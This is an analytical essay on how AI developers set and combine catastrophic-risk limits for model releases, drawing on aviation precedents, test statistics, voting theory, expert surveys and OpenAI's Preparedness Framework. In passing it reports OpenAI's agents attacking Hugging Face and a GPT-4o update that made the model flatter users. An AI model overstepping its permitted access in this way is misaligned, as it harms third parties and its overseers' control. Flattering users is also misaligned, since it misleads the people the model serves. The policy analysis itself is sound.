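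The boundary matters for SpaceX's Starship, whose early test flights fell just short of orbit. The agency classed them as suborbital, so a single limit of 100 per million covered the whole flight. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes SpaceX's request to raise that limit to 200 per million. An AI company similarly has to choose between one limit for a model, the tools the model can use and its next update, and a separate limit for each.

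### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour looks like a separate limit, but it began as a share of a total. As the FAA recounts, British regulators derived it while working on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s and on the general rules that followed:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours.
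2. They estimated that aircraft systems caused about 10% of those accidents, which gave a total for systems of one in 10 million.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 system failures that could be catastrophic.
4. They divided the total equally among the 100, which gave one in a billion for each.

In a single line, 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The regulators originally wanted manufacturers to show that the combined probability of all catastrophic failures was below one in 10 million. They found it impractical to analyse every hazard for this purpose, so they assumed an aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures and limited each to "on the order of" one in a billion. If an aircraft had 300, each with a probability of one in a billion, the total would be three times the intended one. A manufacturer may also use the phrase "on the order of" to justify an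 estimate up to three times higher for each failure, which could triple the total again.

In practice, many failures may be far below the limit, and other rules also apply. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Meeting the numerical limit isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA keeps the numerical limits because, combined with cautious design, they have achieved acceptable safety in service, but it stresses that they are not goals for the accident rate.

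The one-in-a-billion limit was calculated from someone else's figures, so an AI company would need to calculate its own. It would need to set a total acceptable risk, estimate how much of that total comes from its models, and count the ways in which they could cause a catastrophe. Counting these is especially difficult for a general-purpose model, because users keep finding new uses for it.

### When too many tests block a safe model

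Adding limits also makes it more likely that a safe model will fail one by mistake. Suppose a company runs ten independent tests, each of which wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time. The chance that a safe model passes all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the company will block it about 40% of the time. With 20 tests, that rises to about 64%.

Boole's inequality also applies to the tests' mistakes, even if the tests aren't independent. If each of ten tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is between 5% and 50%. It is near 5% if the same faulty grading software causes most of the mistakes.

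The company could bring the total down to about 5% by allowing each test a false-alarm rate of only 0.5%. But a test that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more dangers. Suppose the scores of both safe and dangerous models follow a bell curve, and the average dangerous model scores three standard deviations higher than the average safe one:

| False alarms per test | Safe models blocked by ten tests | Dangerous models missed by the relevant test |
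|---|---|---|
| 12.6% | 74% | 3% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 34% |

The first row shows how a safety margin of half a standard deviation affects the 5% test. Caputo and colleagues recommend larger margins where measurements are less accurate and where the possible harm is more severe. Margins catch more of the dangerous models, but applying one to every test would make it hard for any model to pass.

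Better evidence reduces the chance of both blocking a safe model and missing a danger. Suppose the company runs three independent versions of each 5% test and blocks the model only if it fails at least two versions of the same test. A safe model then fails any one risk assessment 0.7% of the time and at least one of the ten 7% of the time. The chance of missing a danger falls from 9% to about 2%. This triples the amount of testing, and it works only if the three versions' errors differ.

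Rerunning a test whenever a model fails gives both safe and dangerous models more chances to pass. If a dangerous model has a 9% chance of passing each time and the company runs the test up to five times, the model has a 38% chance of passing at least once. A company that allows repeats should therefore count every result, including the failures.

### How many approvals to require

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this kind of trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared organisations in which a project needs everyone's approval, which they called hierarchies, with ones in which a single approval is enough, which they called polyarchies. If each of two independent reviewers approves a project with probability q, the chance that the project goes ahead is

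q² if both must approve

1 − (1 − q)² if either can approve

The second number is larger whenever q is between 0 and 1, whether the project is good or bad. Requiring everyone's approval lets fewer bad projects through but rejects more good ones. Which arrangement is better depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz extended the comparison to committees that require any given number of approvals. For an AI company, the best number k is the one that minimises

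(share of safe models × cost of blocking one × chance that it gets fewer than k approvals) + (share of dangerous models × cost of releasing one × chance that it gets at least k)

Suppose three independent reviewers each approve 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, and one model in ten is dangerous.

| Approvals required | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released | Best if releasing a dangerous model costs |
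|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 49% | Less than 0.6 times as much as blocking a safe one |
| Two | 2.8% | 10% | Between 0.6 and 23 times as much |
| Three | 27% | 0.8% | More than 23 times as much |

If blocking a safe model costs $500 million in lost benefits, the company should require all three approvals when a dangerous release would cost more than about $11 billion. A pandemic would easily cost more than that, but an update that makes a chatbot flatter its users probably wouldn't. The company could therefore reasonably require unanimity for a release that risks a pandemic and a majority for the chatbot update.

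In the model, every reviewer is judging the same thing. Separate risk assessments don't meet this condition, because a biology test provides almost no information about fraud. If an AI model had to pass only seven of ten different assessments, it could fail biology completely and still be deployed. The company can instead let a majority of several assessors decide whether the AI model passes on biological risk, and still require it to pass on each of biology, cyber and fraud.

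### A committee that accepts every risk but rejects the model

Voting on each risk separately can also lead to a different decision than voting on the whole model. Suppose a biologist, a security engineer and an economist are deciding whether a company should release a model. All three agree that it should do so only if every risk is acceptable, but each objects only to the risk in their own field. A majority then accepts each risk, even though all three would vote against the release.

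| Committee member | Biology acceptable? | Cyber acceptable? | Fraud acceptable? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Economist | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each risk, it accepts all three by two votes to one and releases the model. If it votes on the release itself, it rejects the model unanimously. Each member's votes are consistent, so the contradiction comes from how the committee combines them.

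The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in courts, where judges may disagree about separate points of law. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No committee procedure can simultaneously accept every consistent combination of individual opinions, treat all members alike, apply the same rule to every question and always give a complete and consistent result.

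How the panel votes affects which mistakes it makes. Suppose each of the three members judges each of the three risks correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the model is safe, voting risk by risk releases it 72% of the time, while voting on the whole releases it 52% of the time. If one risk is unacceptable, voting risk by risk still releases the model 8.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for voting on the whole. Voting on the whole is more cautious, similar to requiring more approvals.

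Treating all members alike seems the easiest condition to give up here. In the table, the two non-specialists outvote the specialist on every risk. The company could let each specialist decide the question in their own field, which would block the model. But this gives each specialist a veto, so one who raises too many false alarms could hold up every release.

### Many developers, each within its limit

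Even if every company keeps its own total risk low, society faces the combined risk from all of them. Caputo and colleagues note that current discussions tend to focus on individual companies, and that it is hard to determine the overall risk or how much each system adds to it. Suppose there are 15 developers, the upper end of the range that the European Code of Practice's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.5% a year and 14% over ten years.

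Aviation and space regulators also set limits per flight-hour or per launch, so their totals grow with activity. At one catastrophic system failure per 10 million flight-hours, airlines that fly 50 million hours a year would average five failures a year, and airlines that fly 100 million would average ten. But a passenger who flies 20 hours a year faces the same risk when the total doubles, and the additional passengers benefit from their flights. With pandemics, each additional developer can raise the risk for everyone, including people who use none of the models, so a limit per developer is harder to defend than a limit per flight-hour.

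The FAA says it will periodically review its risk limit for launches, considering factors such as the number of launches. An AI regulator could likewise review its limits as the number of developers and models grows.

Adding up the developers' risks can overstate the total. If the same criminals could use any of the 15 models for the same attack, the total may be close to 1 in 1,000 rather than 1.5%, because the attacks would largely be the same events. Withdrawing one model would then barely reduce the risk, so each developer could truthfully claim that its marginal risk was close to zero. No developer's assessment would include the 1 in 1,000 risk, so someone has to assess the models as a group to find it.

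The total risk can also be higher than the sum of the developers' estimates. An attacker might ask one model to plan an attack, another to write the software and a third to translate the messages, without any single request looking dangerous. Each developer would consider its own model safe because that model couldn't carry out the whole attack alone. Caputo and colleagues therefore want risk assessments to be standardised enough for governments to combine them and examine how systems interact.

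A regulator that set a total risk limit of 1 in 1,000 for the 15 developers could give each a limit of 1 in 15,000. If a sixteenth developer appeared, the regulator would have to lower the others' limits unless it had kept part of the total in reserve. Equal limits would also treat a developer with a million users the same as one with a billion. Dividing the total in proportion to expected benefits might be fairer, but the regulator would again have the problem of measuring benefits, and the division could protect large companies from newcomers.

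### Adding a total limit and error rates to a veto rule

A veto rule can keep its separate limits and add one for their sum. If r is the size of each residual risk, t its limit, u a reserve for unidentified risks and T the limit on the total, the rule becomes:

Release only if every rᵢ ≤ tᵢ and r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + u ≤ T

All the quantities need the same unit, such as the yearly chance of a catastrophe or expected deaths. Scores from capability tests can't be added up like this. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure for high-risk systems but sets no value for T.

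The separate limits are still useful because, with only a limit on the total, a company could use almost the whole allowance on one risk and expose one group of people to most of the harm. Within the separate limits, the total lets the company reduce risk where doing so is cheapest. Caputo and colleagues call this a risk budget, under which companies choose their own safeguards as long as the remaining risk is acceptable. They suggest that regulators might instead require particular safeguards while the science is immature or if they don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

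The company also needs to know how often each test makes each kind of mistake. It can estimate false alarms by running the test on models known to be safe, and misses by running it on models that engineers have deliberately made dangerous in a controlled setting. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 5% of dangerous models, the company needs 59 independent cases with no misses. For a miss rate below 1%, it needs 299.

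Few companies will have 299 different dangerous models, and small variations on one model don't count as independent cases. If the error rate is unknown, the company can't tell whether passing the test has reduced the risk by a factor of ten or hardly at all. It should therefore rely less on the result, for example by requiring a second kind of evidence or releasing the model to fewer people.

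## Whether catastrophic probabilities can be estimated well enough to weigh

In the four-risk example, the weighing rule allows the release because the estimated chance of a pandemic, 1 in 100,000 a year, is below the highest acceptable chance of 1.6 in 10,000. That limit is the break-even probability, where the benefits equal the expected losses, and it is 16 times the estimate. The release would still bring a net benefit of $600 million a year if the true chance were ten times the estimate, but it would bring society a net loss of $400 million a year if the true chance were 20 times the estimate.

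The company therefore doesn't need an exact probability, but the room for error depends on the other figures too. If the benefits were $1 billion a year instead of $2 billion, an estimate six times too low would be enough to reverse the decision.

People can't tell by waiting whether a model's risk is above or below the break-even value. If the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 100,000 a year, the probability of a century without one is 99.9%. At the break-even value, it is still 98.4%. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the chance is below the break-even value, people would have to use the model for about 18,700 years without a pandemic.

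### Estimating a chain of events

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries had a similar problem with accidents that had never happened. They developed probabilistic risk assessment, which divides an accident into a chain of events and estimates each one separately. For the pandemic, a simple chain might be:

attempts per year × chance of obtaining a suitable organism × chance of producing enough of it × chance of releasing it so that it spreads

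With ten attempts a year and a 1 in 100 chance at each of the three steps, the annual risk is 10 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000.

Suppose each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the final estimate is uncertain by a factor of about nine, which isn't enough to reverse the decision. But if all four figures are too low by a factor of three, the true chance is 81 times the estimate. They could all be too low if everyone assumed that future attackers would be no more skilled than past ones.

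*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method is harder to apply to AI than to a power grid. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of generators and transformers, but a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways that nobody included in the analysis. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

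They therefore ask assessors to choose a band, such as an order of magnitude, instead of a precise probability. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

A company can decide from a probability band alone if the whole band lies on one side of the break-even value. The band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 includes that value, so a company whose risk falls there needs better evidence.

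### From a benchmark score to a probability

Most of the figures in such a chain come from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one procedure in which experts give a best guess and a range for each figure, discuss their answers, and then estimate again. They do this for AI models at five levels of capability. A risk model often contains tens of figures, and with 30, each expert would have to make 150 judgements twice.

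*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar procedure to one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, criminals trick employees of a large company into giving them access, install malware, and steal data or money. The experts estimated only the chance that the criminals would succeed in developing and deploying the malware.

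The researchers told the experts that this chance was 25% without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. They then presented five hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with a model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder.

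The estimates suggested that the models available at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The evidence behind these figures is thin. Of 20 experts invited, seven completed the two-hour workshop, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. Participants had 15 minutes for each exercise, and some felt drawn towards higher estimates as the exercises got harder.

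The experts, working in two groups, reached different conclusions from the same information. For an exercise that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in the first group, and 33% and 33% in the second. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would benefit greatly from such a model. The second thought that hacking exercises are too tidy to reveal much about real attacks.

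Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but not between the groups, so agreement within a panel is weak evidence that its answer is right. Still, 60% is less than twice 33%, so this disagreement alone would not reverse a decision that can tolerate a 16-fold error. A full risk model would have several such disagreements, though, and these experts didn't have to estimate the starting figure of 25%.

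### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A trial can measure some figures that experts would otherwise have to guess. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind on laboratory work that could be misused.

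Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and nearly all had little experience in biology. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and received goals but no instructions. One group could use the internet but not AI models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

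Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helped. The group with AI also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These results make some benefit likely, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

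A trial large enough to settle the question would be expensive. If AI raises the completion rate from 6.6% to 9.4% (a ratio of 1.42), researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 20 times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had.

A company that wants to use the result also needs a baseline, because the risk a model adds is

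added risk = risk without the model × (ratio − 1)

If the risk of a pandemic without the model is 2.4 in 100,000 a year, a ratio of 1.42 adds about 1 in 100,000, the figure in the four-risk example. A ratio of 2.62 adds 3.9 in 100,000, while a ratio of 0.74 means the model makes a pandemic less likely. All three changes in risk are below the break-even value of 16 in 100,000, so the uncertainty in the trial doesn't change the decision.

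A different assumption about how the steps combine would change the decision. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 2.62 at each of three successive steps, the overall ratio would be 18 and the added risk about 41 in 100,000. The trial gives little support for multiplying the ratios this way. The pooled analysis gives a ratio of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But a company that had only the figure for a typical task might multiply it without noticing how much its decision depended on the multiplication.

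The baseline is also hard to estimate. The 6.6% of participants who succeeded without AI had a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and they were novices, not trained biologists. The trial also measured help from mid-2025 models. Newer models may help more, and users may have become better at getting useful answers.

### Asking 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts directly to estimate the probability of catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, who took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025.

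For each of 24 risks, the experts who knew the field divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm to society such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once for a future in which nobody takes new measures against AI risks and once for a future with practical, cost-effective measures. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

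| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | 95% interval | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | At least 5% |

The intervals describe the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the range of the experts' opinions. Suppose half of the 84 people who claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks had answered 1% and the other half 41%. The average would be 21%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 25%, which is narrower than the published one. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, which is the figure a release committee needs.

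The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is equivalent to about 4.6% a year, or 4,600 times the pandemic estimate in the four-risk example. But the two figures measure different things. The panel considered all AI systems in the world, included cyberattacks and conventional weapons, and counted a $100 billion loss as catastrophic. A company can't calculate its own model's risk by dividing the panel's figure by the number of models on the market.

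It also can't add up the rows of the table, because the categories overlap. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts didn't estimate the chance of at least one of the five catastrophes. If each average is correct, that chance could be anywhere from 21.5% to 89.9%.

The averages may also be too high. The panelists were AI risk specialists, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because one tournament counted only events that killed at least about 800 million people.

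Saeri and colleagues consider their averages consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That may be accurate enough to compare 24 risks, but an error of that size would cover most of the gap between the example company's estimate and the break-even value.

### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Koessler and colleagues prefer capability thresholds because risk estimates are unreliable. Researchers have few incidents to learn from and don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and weaknesses in society's defences.

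They still want companies to use risk estimates to inform these thresholds, but not to determine them. If an estimate suggests that a threshold is too lenient, for example, the company may keep the threshold because it has good reasons to distrust the estimate or because the capability brings large benefits.

The main objection is that a capability threshold still depends on a judgement about probability, but leaves it unstated. Suppose a company permits any model that adds no more than one in a million to an attacker's chance of causing a pandemic. With ten attempts a year, a model at that limit adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk. With 200 attempts, it adds 1 in 5,000, which is above the break-even value. The model would pass the same test in both cases, so the committee could not tell from the result that the danger had grown.

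Capability thresholds can also be stricter than necessary when companies ask mainly whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely that is. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to do this. Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but in the laboratory trial they gave novices at most modest help. A threshold based on the written tests alone might have blocked a model that added little risk.

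Without a common unit for capabilities, thresholds that sound equally strict can also permit very different amounts of expected harm. Suppose a company stops a release when a model matches an expert in either biology or hacking. If a model just below the biology threshold carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion pandemic, and one just below the hacking threshold carries a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 billion attack, their expected losses are $1 billion and $100 million a year. The biology threshold then permits ten times as much expected harm as the hacking threshold.

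Only a risk estimate can reveal such a difference, and a poor estimate produces a poor correction. The approach that Koessler and colleagues recommend lets people make the estimate once, with time to discuss it, rather than in the days before a launch. But an error in that estimate affects every later decision that uses the threshold. The company could reduce this danger by publishing the estimates of attackers' number and skill that each threshold relies on, and reviewing the threshold when those estimates change.

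### Who makes the estimate

A company can lower its risk estimate without any new evidence by choosing a convenient baseline. Koessler and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the baseline for marginal risk should include models that competitors are expected to release. If a company assumes that a rival's next model would create 90% of the same pandemic risk anyway, its estimate of marginal risk falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. The rival can make the same argument, and each company may then behave recklessly partly because it expects the other to.

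Bias can also raise estimates. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that experts who rate only their own field may be especially concerned about it. Some panel members worked for organisations with commercial or political interests in AI.

Using estimates to set capability thresholds in advance weakens a company's incentive to produce low ones, because no particular launch depends on the figure. Koessler and colleagues think some of the incentive remains, since people can still predict which decisions a threshold will affect. They also recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. Such data could help test the people who make the estimates. Nobody can check a forecast of 1 in 100,000 a year, but if an assessor also forecasts how many misuse attempts the company will detect next quarter,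 others can soon check the assessor's record.

### When experts disagree

Suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic in the four-risk example, and the company has no reason to trust one more than another:

| Estimate | Net value of a release per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1.6 billion |
| 1 in a million | $1.59 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.5 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.6 billion |
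| 1 in 1,000 | −$8.4 billion |

The middle estimate is 1 in 100,000, which favours release. The average is 2.2 in 10,000, which is above the break-even value and favours refusal. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the right figure for calculating expected loss. But the average gives the most worried expert nearly all the influence. Without that person, it falls to 2.8 in 100,000 and the company would release the model, so whoever chooses the panel may in effect choose the result.

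A committee that sees only "1 in 100,000" or "2.2 in 10,000" can't tell how much the figure depends on one expert. It would learn more from seeing the full range of estimates and the break-even value. Four experts put the risk below that value and one puts it about six times higher, so the committee can concentrate on why that expert disagrees.

Smaller disagreements about each step may explain the gap between the experts' estimates. In the simple chain described earlier, an expert who gave attackers a 1 in 22 chance at each of the three steps, instead of 1 in 100, would arrive at about 1 in 1,000 for the whole chain. The experts might also agree about the steps but expect very different numbers of attempts.

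Better evidence can be very valuable in such a case. Based on the average estimate, the company should refuse the release and gain nothing. A study that showed whether the most worried expert was right would let the company release the model in the other four cases, where release is worth an average of $1.32 billion a year. The study would therefore be worth about $1.06 billion for each year the model was in use. Even if it were wrong one time in ten, it would be worth about $780 million a year.

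The company should gather only evidence that bears on the disagreement. Murray and colleagues concluded that more hacking exercises wouldn't have reconciled their two groups, who disagreed about what such exercises show. They recommend using tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift trials, and combining methods that have different weaknesses.

If the worried expert expects novices to succeed more often with the model's help, a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues could show whether that is plausible. If the expert expects more people to attempt an attack, a laboratory trial wouldn't help. The best evidence about attempts would probably come from intelligence agencies, and the company would have to persuade a government to share it or decide without it.

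## How AI developers made release decisions in 2025 and 2026

A release committee that can't reliably estimate the probability of catastrophe can still follow a written rule about what a model can do. OpenAI adopted such a rule in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Several of its later decisions are public in enough detail to compare with the rule.

### A limit on the worst score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, which includes a model's ability to acquire resources or copy itself. Staff rated each risk low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

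The overall rating was the highest in any category, so this was the maximum rule with a limit attached:

Release only if max(cyber, weapons, persuasion, autonomy) ≤ medium

OpenAI let one category trigger the restrictions because a model's abilities don't all improve at the same rate. A company that waited for every rating to rise could release a model that was dangerous in only one way. OpenAI also acknowledged that the categories were likely to interact, but its rule didn't account for this. It could release a model rated medium on all four risks on the same terms as a model rated medium on one and low on the rest.

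OpenAI's release of the original GPT-4o in 2024 is a mild example of a developer reporting a raised risk and proceeding. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* rated the model low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion. The overall rating was the highest of the four, so it was medium, just within the limit for release. If OpenAI had instead numbered the levels 1 to 4 and averaged them, a model rated critical in persuasion and low in everything else would have scored 1.75, which is below medium.

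The framework was less strict about who applied the rule. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, but the CEO, or someone the CEO chose, made the decision. The CEO could also decide without the group, and the board could reverse the decision. The firm limit on the ratings therefore depended on a company executive accepting that the ratings were right.

### The 2025 revision

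OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium capability levels and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. High capability requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

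| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with a release threshold | Cyber, weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Every rating medium or lower after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" each severe risk |
| Can good results elsewhere offset a bad one? | No | No |
| Do benefits count in the test? | No | No |
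| Do rivals' models count? | No provision | Yes, under certain conditions |
| Who decides? | The CEO or a delegate; the board can reverse | OpenAI's leadership; a board committee oversees |

One risk can still block a release, but the decision now depends more on judgement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the model's capability, how harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk other companies' models already create. OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain, so reviewers could agree on the evidence but disagree about whether the remaining risk is "sufficiently" low.

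Benefits aren't a factor in this test, although they influence the policy in other ways. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from the same capabilities it tracks as dangerous. The company also wants the group to recommend the safeguards that disrupt its work least while still controlling the risk. Disruption can therefore affect which safeguards OpenAI chooses, but large benefits can't justify inadequate ones.

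The revision also narrowed the range of harms that can block a release under the framework. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the four-risk example, only the $10 trillion pandemic is that large. The other three risks, which are the $200 million of fraud, the bad medical advice and the $10 billion cyberattack, are below the threshold, although together they make up four-fifths of the expected loss. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with smaller harms, but those measures aren't part of this rule.

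OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it concluded that persuasion risks don't meet the definition of severe harm. It now handles them through rules on how people may use its products and investigations of misuse. Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low. In the 2023 version, OpenAI used a high persuasion rating as its worked example of a result that would block a release, but the same rating would not block a release under the 2025 version.

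OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics with no release threshold. A tracked risk has to be measurable, and OpenAI can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The physical barriers to building a bomb are also high. The measurability requirement can exempt a risk from the strictest checks because the company can't test for it, even if the possible harm is enormous.

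The 2025 version partly solves the problem of a baseline that moves with every release. For biological and chemical weapons, it compares the help a model provides with the help available from 2021 tools. But when the Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards, it considers the risk from models that other companies have already released, so that judgment still depends on a moving baseline.

### When a rival releases first

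Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and weaker protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The effect of this clause depends on how the company measures an increase. Suppose OpenAI's model adds 1 in a million to the yearly chance of a pandemic with a strict filter and 1 in 100,000 with a looser one. If it is the only such model, loosening the filter multiplies the total risk by ten. But if a rival has already released a model that adds 1 in 10,000, and the two risks add together, loosening the filter raises the total by only about 9%.

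The added risk is the same in both cases, about 0.9 in 100,000 a year. For a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, that is an expected loss of $90 million a year. A company that looks at the percentage could call the second increase small, even though both increases add the same expected loss.

Supporters of the clause can reply that strict safeguards do less good once attackers have an easier alternative. If criminals would use the rival's model anyway, loosening OpenAI's filter might add almost no risk. That is plausible when users can choose freely between models, but less so when OpenAI's model is cheaper, more capable or more widely available. The requirement to stay stricter than the rival limits how far one company can loosen its safeguards, but safeguards could still decline gradually if several companies each settle slightly above the weakest.

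Developers borrow from each other's policies. OpenAI based its criteria for tracked risks partly on Meta's framework, and its reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such policies commonly include conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight. It also stresses that each company has its own approach, so the details of OpenAI's rule don't necessarily apply elsewhere.

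### Rewriting the rule near the limit

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new legal requirements. The company said that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company made both decisions because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first set out in 2023, and it wanted closer monitoring and earlier safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also shown weaknesses in OpenAI's security, although the company said the changes were not only a response to that incident.

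In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. But by the time it announced the rewrite, it had already said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, was at that level for cyberattacks. A company that revises a limit when a model is close to it can tailor the new limit to that model, which fixing limits in advance is supposed to prevent.

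In this case, OpenAI announced changes towards more caution. It had paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training intended for deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned training run. Business Today quotes OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese as saying that staff couldn't proceed with their workloads until the new requirements were met. This is how a veto works in practice, because the length of the delay wasn't a reason to shorten it. Even so, outsiders need to see both versions of a rule to know whether a rewrite has made it stricter.

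### The GPT-4o update that no category covered

In the same month that OpenAI published its 2025 framework, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. The framework could hardly have stopped the update, because it applies to frontier models and to updates that have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold without suitable safeguards. Agreeing too readily with users does not make a model better at biology or hacking.

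The old persuasion category probably wouldn't have caught the problem either, because it measured how well a model could change people's beliefs, and the update tended to confirm beliefs they already had. The danger was also hard to express as a capability, because the earlier model could flatter people too but did so less often.

OpenAI used ordinary judgement to weigh the testers' unease against the good results. Nobody had stated how much unease would outweigh a given level of user approval. A formal weighing rule might have exposed that gap before the release, but it wouldn't necessarily have changed the decision, because the testers could offer only a vague impression.

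### Restricted release

A company can release a model while restricting who uses it, switching off some functions, limiting the number of users or watching certain requests more closely. OpenAI's 2023 framework mentioned deployment to trusted parties as a safeguard that might lower a model's risk rating from high to medium. The 2025 version lists "trust-based access" alongside training a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its use.

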